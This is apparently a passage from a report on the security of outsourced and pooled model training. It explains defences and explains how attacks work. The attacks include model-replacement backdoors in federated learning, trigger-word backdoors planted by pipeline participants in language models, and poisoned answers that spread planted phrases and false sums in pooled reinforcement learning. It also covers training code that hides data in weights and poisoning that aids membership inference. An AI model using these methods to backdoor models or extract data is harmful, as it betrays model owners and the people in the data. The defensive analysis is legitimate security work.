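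Later papers try to reduce this problem. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) criticises Krum and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, for discarding updates that may be useful. It notes that another method, FLTrust, needs the coordinator to hold a trusted dataset. A group of hospitals may not have such a dataset, or the dataset may lack examples of the rare disease.

*FedSurrogate* (2026) replaces only the layers of a suspicious update where signs of a backdoor are concentrated, using the same layers from the most similar trusted participant. An honest hospital flagged by mistake would still contribute to the other layers, but its changes to the replaced layers would be lost.

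### How a backdoor survives averaging

A participant who simply trains a backdoored model and submits it usually achieves little in federated learning. The average dilutes its contribution, and later rounds make the model forget the backdoor. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed how an attacker can get around this with a method they called model replacement. In words, the coordinator's rule is

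new model = old model + (η / n) × sum of the participants' changes

where n is the number of participants and η is the coordinator's learning rate. To turn the joint model into a backdoored model X, the attacker multiplies its own change, X minus the old model, by n / η. With ten participants and η = 1, it multiplies the change by ten, which cancels the division by ten. Late in training the honest changes are small, so the new model ends up close to X after a single round. Smaller multipliers replaced the model only partly but still gave good accuracy on the backdoor task.

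Clipping is an obvious defence against such a large update, and it pushes the attacker towards many smaller ones. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than a gradual attack over several rounds. It adds that several attackers working together are more dangerous than one, because a lone gradual attacker has to use more poisoned data, which is easier to detect, and the model may still forget the backdoor.

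The coordinator also needs to see individual updates. If the system reveals only their sum, to protect participants' data, the coordinator can't take a median or find out who sent a strange update.

### Language models trained by strangers

Ordinary training on many chips combines the chips' gradients after every step, but home and office internet connections are too slow for this. Open projects therefore let each participant train alone for a while and then share a compressed summary of how its weights changed, known as a pseudo-gradient. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges. At four bytes per weight, an uncompressed update to the 72-billion-parameter model would be 288 gigabytes. Compression reduced this by a factor of more than 146, to about 2 gigabytes. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about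 70 seconds of communication, so the machines spent 94.5% of their time computing.

The same team had earlier done a smaller run, Templar-1B. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believed it was the first pretraining run anyone could join without approval. The same year, Prime Intellect, a company that organises distributed training, opened a reinforcement learning run to strangers, described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025). The table compares these with two runs that admitted only approved participants.

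| Run | Organiser | Who could join | Type of training | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | Approved participants | Pretraining on 1 trillion tokens | 10 billion |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | Approved participants | Pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens | 40 billion |
| Templar-1B (2025) | Templar | Anyone | Pretraining on 100–200 billion tokens | 1.2 billion |
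| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Prime Intellect | Anyone | Reinforcement learning | 32 billion |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI, the team behind Templar | Anyone, though participants were expected to have at least eight B200 chips | Pretraining on 1.1 trillion tokens | 72 billion |

Gensyn, another company in the field, has developed a method that lets participants train different models and share only the models' answers.

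Covenant AI's claim to the largest pooled pretraining run is disputed. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. Its claim concerns size and connection speed, so it provides no evidence about how well a project can check strangers' work. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, reports that Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of chips, including some in gaming computers.

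These models take far less computation to train than frontier models. At an estimated six calculations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, an old model trained in the usual way on almost twice as many tokens. Admitting strangers therefore did not visibly ruin the model, but a hidden backdoor would leave an ordinary test score like this one unchanged.

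### How Templar checks and pays participants

Templar-1B and Covenant-72B both ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital tokens. A checking system called Gauntlet decided whose updates to use and how much to pay for them. It did not repeat anyone's training. A program called a validator tried out a participant's update and measured how much it improved the model:

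score = loss before the update − loss after the update

In the taxi-fare example, the loss at a weight of 2 is 2.5. An honest update that moves the weight to 2.5 lowers the loss to 0.625 and scores 1.875. An update that moves the weight to 1.3 raises the loss to 7.225 and scores −4.725. Because scores vary a lot from round to round, Gauntlet converts them into a ranking that builds up over time, like a chess rating.

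The validator also makes quick checks on more participants. Each update has to arrive on time and in the right format. Participants also send two numbers from each part of their model so the validator can see whether they have fallen behind. Each failure multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut that part to about 24% of its original value.

Scoring each update by its result lets participants use more data than required or adjust their settings, which replay audits and refereed delegation with *Verde* would not allow. Lidin and colleagues wanted to reward such improvements. However, an update can lower the loss on ordinary text and also plant a backdoor, in which case Gauntlet would pay the attacker for the useful part of the update.

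In Templar-1B, the model used the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants, but the validators could fully evaluate only five participants a round. Even if those 15 had been the only participants, each would on average have gone unevaluated in two rounds out of three. Lidin and colleagues admit that malicious behaviour may escape detection and that a single huge update could do damage before the attacker's score falls. To prevent such damage, they rescaled all updates to the same size. Covenant-72B instead scaled them relative to the median size.

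Templar-1B then applied only the sign of the combined update, moving every weight up or down by a fixed amount. This helps in the ten-participant example, where clipping leaves an average of 0.8 and taking the sign restores it to +1. It might do harm when the honest participants' updates would leave a weight unchanged. If nine send exactly 0 and one sends −1, the average is only −0.1, but its sign is −1, so the weight moves a full step in the lone participant's direction. Honest updates are rarely all zero, and the Templar experiments did not test this case.

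### Fake identities and copied work

Voting and median rules assume that each participant is a different person or organisation. An attacker can violate that assumption by registering many times, which is called a Sybil attack. This is hard to do when the participants are hospitals that sign contracts, but easier in an open project, where anyone can register.

Payment creates a milder version of the same problem, because some participants want the reward without doing the work. On Templar, updates were visible to everyone, so a participant could copy someone else's and submit it before the round closed. A participant could also register several times and upload the same update under each name.

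Gauntlet discourages both by assigning different training text to each registration. An update should improve the model more on the text its sender was assigned than on other text. If the sender ignored the assigned text, the two improvements are about equal on average, so the score tends towards zero. In Covenant-72B, a participant whose update helped more on other text received a negative score. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 had theirs used. The difference includes technical failures and weak but honest work as well as any cheating, so it does not measure cheating alone.

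Gauntlet's payment formula discourages splitting one set of machines into many identities. It subtracts the lowest score from everyone's score, squares the result and pays each participant in proportion. Suppose the lowest score is zero and scores are proportional to computing power. Ten chips under one name then earn 10² = 100 shares, while the same chips under ten names earn 10 × 1² = 10. But splitting can earn more if a smaller machine scores almost as well as a large one. For example, two identities that each score 8 together earn 2 × 8² = 128 shares, more than the 100 earned by a single identity that scores 10.

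This formula does little to stop an attacker who wants influence rather than money. Templar-1B gave each selected update the same weight, so an attacker whose identities supplied five of the 15 selected updates would control a third of the combined update. Covenant-72B made identities more expensive by expecting each to run at least eight B200 chips. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, five identities would cost about $4,800 a day, though the attacker could earn some of that back from the network by doing honest work in most rounds.

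Covenant's participant count is also a poor measure of how many owners were involved. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 registrations and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because registrations can change hands. But one owner can hold several registrations, so the number of independent owners could be lower than 70.

How a network pays participants also affects their behavior. An earlier Bittensor project had participants each train a separate model and rewarded only the winner. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) replaced this with cooperative training and pay in proportion to work done. That gives weaker participants a reason to stay, but gives everyone a reason to exaggerate how much they did. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) studied nearly two years of data from the network and proposed tying rewards more closely to performance.

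Participants also have to trust whoever runs the checks. In Templar-1B, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose whose updates counted and told newcomers where to download the model. A dishonest validator in that position could have favoured updates from identities it controlled or directed newcomers to an altered model. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of having much more control over the network than its public image suggested. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations.

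### Controlling one part of a model

A model can be too large for a participant's machine, so some projects split it by layers. One machine runs the first layers and passes its results to the next machine, forming a pipeline. A participant in the middle sees neither the whole model nor the whole dataset. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that such a participant can still plant a backdoor. When the trigger word was present, the share of the model's responses aligned with the intended behaviour dropped from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked in 60% of cases.

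Krum and the median don't protect a pipeline, because they compare updates from participants who did the same job. The simplest check is to give every job to two machines, but then in a pool of 320, only 160 do new work. *SENTINEL* (2026) instead checks the signals passed between layers, without duplicating every machine. It needs an initial period of training before the public joins, so the organiser must first supply or find trusted machines.

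### Poisoned answers in pooled reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to share over the internet because participants can exchange written answers instead of updates. In one common method, several answers to the same question form a group. A program gives each answer a reward r, often 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training then uses the advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

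Training makes every word in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, even irrelevant ones. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) examined this weakness in *Hail to the Thief*. Suppose an attacker wrote three of the twelve answers in a group, all correct but containing an irrelevant phrase. If three of the nine honest answers are also correct, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the phrase along with the correct reasoning.

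The researchers tested this on 1.5-billion-parameter models, with one attacker among four participants. Within about 40 rounds, nearly all of the honest participants' answers contained the planted phrase. A false sum, such as 2 + 2 = 5, appeared in about 90% of the cases where it could. More than half of the programs written by honest models used a code library chosen by the attacker. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of the answers, which would make the finished model more expensive to run.

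Attacks by a small minority were much more effective when each participant chose its own questions, because an attacker then wrote every answer in a group. When all participants answered the same questions, the planted-phrase attack failed if only a very small share of them were attackers.

One defence checks whether each word is among the shared model's 50 most likely choices, and so could plausibly have come from that model. This stopped the planted phrase and the malicious library. It missed the false sums, probably because "5" is a plausible enough continuation, and the long answers, which the model really had written. The check also requires all participants to have the same model.

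The other defence uses a separate language model to judge every answer. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Answers with the planted phrase | Answers with false sums | Good honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, explains its reasoning first | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion parameters, gives only a verdict | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
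| 7 billion parameters, explains its reasoning first | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, explains its reasoning first | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

The training runs used the judge in the first row, which rejected a quarter of the good answers. It blocked the planted phrase and the malicious library. The false sums spread until about round 50, then the models unlearned them. The judge did not stop the long answers, and the researchers suggest a length limit for those. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, so a real attacker might do better.

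Blagoev and colleagues rejected a simpler filter that would discard answers with unusual rewards. Early in training, a model learns most from its few lucky successes, and the filter would remove them, just as filtering out unusual patients would remove those with rare diseases.

Participants who are paid for their answers can also save money by using an old or altered copy of the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a check for this. Participants send a four-byte summary of the model's internal values for each word, and a validator compares it with values from the correct checkpoint, allowing for small differences between chips. A match shows that the right model processed the text, but the text could still be harmful.

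### When pooling is worth the risk

Federated learning may be the only way for hospitals to train on one another's records. Contracts make fake identities unlikely, so the main risks are a dishonest employee, an intruder or bad data at one hospital. The coordinator should limit the size of updates and keep each one for later investigation. It should also ask a hospital about unusual updates before discarding them, since the hospital may be able to show that it treats unusual patients.

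The company with the 7-billion-parameter model has much less reason to pool its training. Free machines would save it very little, and it would lose the ability to repeat its training exactly, which could reveal a single altered step. Open pooling makes more sense for a group that wants to pretrain a large model and can't afford a data centre. Such a group can use scoring like Gauntlet's to keep out useless work, but it has no comparable check for backdoors and should restrict what the finished model is allowed to do.

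## Judging what outsiders can copy or extract

The owner has at least some chance of finding a backdoor or a skipped step in the finished model, because both change it. Copying does not change the model. In the taxi-fare example, an honest step moves the weight to 2.5 whether or not the provider keeps a copy of the ride records and the new weight. Either way, the hashes match, a second provider gets the same result, and a replay audit passes. A mathematical proof of correct training would not reveal the copying either.

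### What a host can see

The host of an ordinary rented machine can read the customer's data, code and weights. The table lists these for the company with the 7-billion-parameter model, with copying times that assume a connection of one gigabit per second.

| Item | Size | Time to copy | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 sample replies | About 29 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | Writing that cost $192,000 |
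| Finished weights | 28 gigabytes | 4 minutes | The whole model |
| Full checkpoint | 84 gigabytes | 11 minutes | The model and the means to continue its training |
| Checkpoint with low-rank adaptation | 61 megabytes | 0.5 seconds | Everything the run added to the pretrained model |
| Settings and training program | Usually a few megabytes | Under a second | The results of earlier experiments |

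The small files are harder to protect because someone watching the network might notice 28 gigabytes leaving but would probably miss 29 megabytes. If the company started from a model that anyone can download, the 61-megabyte checkpoint is all a competitor needs. The host can also read the memory from below the company's software, where the company's monitoring would not detect it.

The Mercor breach showed that thieves target AI suppliers, but none of the incidents described so far involves a compute provider copying a customer's training run.

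### Training code that hides data in the model

A company that trains on its own machines can still lose its data through the training code. In 2017, developers could buy training programs on online marketplaces and run them on private data without knowing how they worked. One marketplace, Algorithmia, advised customers with sensitive data to use only programs that couldn't reach the internet. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that blocking internet access was not enough to protect the data.

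The attacker in this setting writes the training code but never sees the data or watches the run. The code can't send messages while it runs, and the client erases everything afterwards except the model. The client then measures the model's accuracy and checks that it doesn't do much better on the training examples than on new ones. If the model passes, the client publishes the weights or lets people send it queries. The data can therefore reach the attacker only through the finished model.

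The attack works because a model usually has much more capacity than its task requires. The malicious code uses the spare capacity to store training data in a form the attacker knows how to read back. In one experiment, a text classifier stored 70% of its 10,000 training documents in its weights. Its accuracy was 80.6%, the same as when it was trained without the malicious code.

The attack also worked, more slowly, when the attacker could only send queries. It recovered 17 recognisable faces from the training data of a classifier that labelled faces as male or female, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.9%. Recovering one face took 10,000 queries because each answer revealed only one of two labels. A limit on queries would have hindered this attacker, but such limits have no effect once the weights are public.

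Storing whole records takes up a lot of a model's capacity. In *Robust Membership Encoding*, Song and Shokri (2020) had the training code store only whether a chosen record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset has the same disease. They stored this information for 10,000 patients' records from Texas hospitals, a fifth of the training data. Of the records that the attacker then identified as training data, 97% really were, and the model was as accurate as one trained normally. The hidden information survived fine-tuning and the removal of some weights, unless these changes seriously damaged the model's accuracy.

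Both papers tested only small models, not large language models. Space would not be the obstacle, though, because the example company's weights take up about a thousand times as much storage as its replies.

A replay audit would not expose malicious training code, because an auditor who runs the same program gets the same weights. The company has to check the program itself. It can install specific versions of common libraries, compare their hashes with the published ones, and have someone read any training code that few other people use. Keeping the weights private would also force an attacker to rely on querying the model.

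### What a contributor and a user can do together

In the earlier inventory, a data vendor can read only the examples it delivers. That is true during training, but may not be afterwards if the vendor, or someone it works with, can query the finished model. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) found in *Truth Serum* that a contributor can poison a dataset so that the model reveals more about other people's records.

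Membership inference attacks work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, but for most records the difference is too small to be useful. An attacker who contributes data can enlarge it by adding copies of the record with the wrong label. If the original is also in the training data, its correct label conflicts with the copies and noticeably changes the model's answer. Correctly labelled copies wouldn't help, because the model would then learn the record whether or not the original was there.

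In a test on small pictures, the attacker set the method to flag only one in 1,000 pictures that were not in the training data. At that setting it recognised 7% of those that were. Eight poisoned examples per target raised this to 59%. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person's picture is in the dataset. Without poison, a positive result raises that chance to

(0.01 × 0.07) / (0.01 × 0.07 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 41%

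With poison, the same calculation gives 86%. The poison also makes the attacker about eight times as likely to get a positive result when the picture is in the training data.

Tramèr and colleagues also hid six-digit numbers in the training text of small language models. An attacker who knew the words before a number needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find it. Adding poisoned passages alone reduced the number of guesses only by a factor of about 3.5. The median fell to 230 when the attacker added 64 poisoned passages and also chose the words before the number. Choosing those words is difficult, although an attacker might do it by sending the victim a message just before the victim writes down the secret.

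Organisations that pool their data, such as two hospitals, can use cryptography to train a model together without showing each other any records. This hides the records during training but doesn't limit what someone can learn about them from the finished model. When the attacker supplied half of the data, poisoning cut the error rate of membership inference on the other party's records by a factor of eight.

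Duddu and colleagues use this and other earlier work to explain when attackers benefit from cooperating. Poisoning can add unusual examples, which models tend to memorise, and it can increase the difference between how a model behaves on records it has seen and on those it hasn't. Both effects help a later user who wants to know who or what was in the data. In the survey's own experiment, however, poisoning did not make the model easier to copy through queries.

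Another of the survey's five experiments combined two attacks without poisoning any data. The first attacker could see the gradients, as a party to federated learning might, and used them to reconstruct some of the training photos of celebrities. The second attacker tried to tell whether one sex made up 50% or 90% of the people in the training set, by training imitation models on sets with each make-up and comparing their behaviour with the real model's. Using only unrelated photos, the second attacker was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing three-quarters of those photos with the reconstructed ones raised this to 87.7%.

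Reconstructed records helped much less with membership inference. On one dataset, the detection rate rose from 1.5% to 3.5% when reconstructions replaced half of the attacker's own records, but fell to 2.1% when they replaced three-quarters. Duddu and colleagues suspect that errors in the reconstructions add up.

A host that can read the dataset does not need any of this. Cooperation matters mainly for parties with little access, so the company should also consider what each pair of them could learn together. One person can fill both roles, for example by writing training examples for a vendor and later using the finished chatbot as a customer.

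### Hardware that keeps the host out

An owner who doesn't want the host to read the data can rent a machine with a trusted execution environment. This is hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator, keeps its data encrypted and certifies which software is running. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works on a server with Intel processors and Nvidia's B200 chips:

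1. The processor encrypts the customer's part of the memory with keys that the host's software never receives. It also detects attempts to alter that memory.
2. The B200 chips start in a confidential mode, in which the hardware encrypts their traffic with the processor and with each other.
3. The hardware produces a signed report on the software loaded at the start, a step called attestation. The customer can trace the signature back to the manufacturers.
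4. The chips release the keys for the session only after the report passes the check. The customer can wait until then before sending any data.

Nvidia's older H100 chips also have a confidential mode, and AMD makes processors with a similar protection. The measured slowdowns in the table come from Asad and Grunseid for the B200 and from Chrapek and Copik's *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) for the H100.

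| Work | Chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 13% |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its weights for each token | Eight B200s | 11% |
| Answering requests with a 229-billion-parameter model | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Answering requests with an 8-billion-parameter model, using unmodified software | One B200 | 34–39% |
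| Answering requests | H100 | 4–8% |

The calculations run at almost full speed. The delay comes from moving encrypted data, and eight chips training together must exchange a lot of it at every step. The 34–39% loss instead occurred because the software stopped to wait for each encrypted transfer. With modified software, the slowdown on a single chip was usually under 1%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of speed on the H100, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

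For the example company, a 13% longer run would add about $150 to the $1,152 bill, if the machines cost the same per hour. A frontier developer can't extrapolate from these figures as easily, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single server, and confidential mode blocks the direct route data normally takes between chips in different servers. They didn't measure how much the detour slows training, or test whether the protection holds. They also work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures.

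### Breaking into the protected machine

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, describes a physical attack on this kind of hardware. The researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption gives the same output whenever the same data goes to the same place in memory, and these patterns let the researchers work out secret keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

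Some of the stolen keys are used to sign attestation reports. An attacker with one of these keys can send a customer a valid-looking report while running the job on Nvidia chips without protection. The attack affects both Intel and AMD processors, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to fix the problem.

SecurityWeek notes that the attacker needs physical access to the machine. This rules out remote intruders and other customers, but not the host, who always has physical access. A rogue employee at a large cloud company would still have to open a server and install the device without colleagues noticing. A stranger who contributes a machine to open pooled training has no colleagues who might notice, so attestation from that machine is weaker evidence.

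Even if nobody tampers with the hardware, it doesn't protect against everyone in the company's inventory:

| Risk | What a trusted execution environment does |
|---|---|
| Another customer or a remote intruder reads the data or weights | Makes this much harder |
| The host changes weights in memory | Makes this much harder without physical access |
| The host skips steps and invents the records | Prevents this if the certified program signs its own records |
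| The host attaches a device to the memory | May fail, as the 2025 attack showed |
| The training code hides data in the model | Nothing, because the code runs inside the protected area |
| Someone poisoned the data or the pretrained model | Nothing, because the certified program trains on whatever it receives |
| Users extract private data through queries | Nothing, because they use the finished model normally |

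### Sending less, splitting the work and keeping logs

The simplest protection is to keep data away from the host. The company can replace names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders before uploading anything, and keep its test set on its own machines. Hospital records are harder to clean, because an age, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may identify a patient without a name. Removing those details could also make the records useless for training. For instance, a model that suggests doses needs the patient's age.

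The company could also split the data between two providers, which would limit the damage from a leak but make cheating harder to detect. Suppose each provider has an independent 1% chance of leaking the data it receives. If both get the full dataset so that the company can compare their results, the chance that all of it leaks is about 2%. If each gets a different half, the chance of some leak is still about 2%, but the chance that the whole dataset leaks drops to 0.01%. However, the company can no longer check one provider's results against the other's, and the second provider has to start from the weights the first one produced.

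Access logs record who opened which files and when. They can reveal an employee who looks at data without a reason, and after a break-in they help investigators identify which records may have been exposed. The machine should send each entry to a system the company controls, because a thief with enough access could delete entries stored on the host. Reading the machine's memory directly from the host leaves no entry, so an empty log doesn't prove that nobody copied anything.

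A company can also trace a leak by adding a few invented customers to the dataset, different ones for each provider. If an invented customer turns up on a criminal forum, the company knows which provider's copy leaked. A thief who uses the data privately would escape notice.

### Limiting what the model reveals

None of these measures prevents a finished model from revealing its training data to users. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training, so that no single record can change the result much. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible results. Training is differentially private if

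P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

for every choice of D, D′ and S. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects better. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, replacing one person's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

The noise reduces accuracy, and the taxi company can calculate by how much for a simple statistic. Suppose it publishes its average price per kilometre and limits each ride's price to between 0 and 20 euros. Changing one of n rides moves the average by at most 20 / n euros. A standard method adds noise with an average size of 20 / (n × ε) euros, which satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The second column below shows the highest possible detection rate for an attacker who wrongly flags one absent record in 1,000.

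| ε | Highest possible detection rate | Average error with 100 rides | Average error with 10,000 rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 2.00 euros | 0.02 euros |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.20 euros | 0.002 euros |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.05 euros | 0.0005 euros |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.025 euros | 0.00025 euros |

If the true price is 3 euros, strong protection makes the published average useless with only 100 rides but barely affects its accuracy with 10,000. At ε = 8, the guarantee places almost no limit on this attacker, although real attacks may be much less successful than the limit allows.

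To train a model with differential privacy, the program limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the total at every step. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so a longer run needs more noise to keep the same ε. The loss of accuracy depends on the task and the amount of data, and it is largest for rare cases, as it is when a coordinator takes the median of hospitals' updates.

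Tramèr and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds when someone has poisoned the data, because the definition covers every possible dataset. At ε = 1, the eight poisoned examples that raised detection to 59% could not have raised it above 0.27%. But the guarantee applies to one record at a time, so a patient with ten records could need an ε ten times smaller for the same protection.

Differential privacy doesn't protect the data from the host, which reads the records before the program adds any noise. A host that knows the random numbers could also subtract the noise afterwards, and malicious training code could leave it out. The owner therefore needs trustworthy code and a secret source of randomness.

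The example company may not need differential privacy. Its vendor wrote the replies to sample requests, so if the requests are invented, the data describe no real customers. The company is mainly concerned that a competitor might copy the replies or the weights, and the noise that differential privacy adds to training wouldn't prevent that. A hospital that rents machines has more reason to accept the accuracy lost to this noise. It should combine differential privacy with protected hardware, because it has to keep patient records from both the host and the model's later users.
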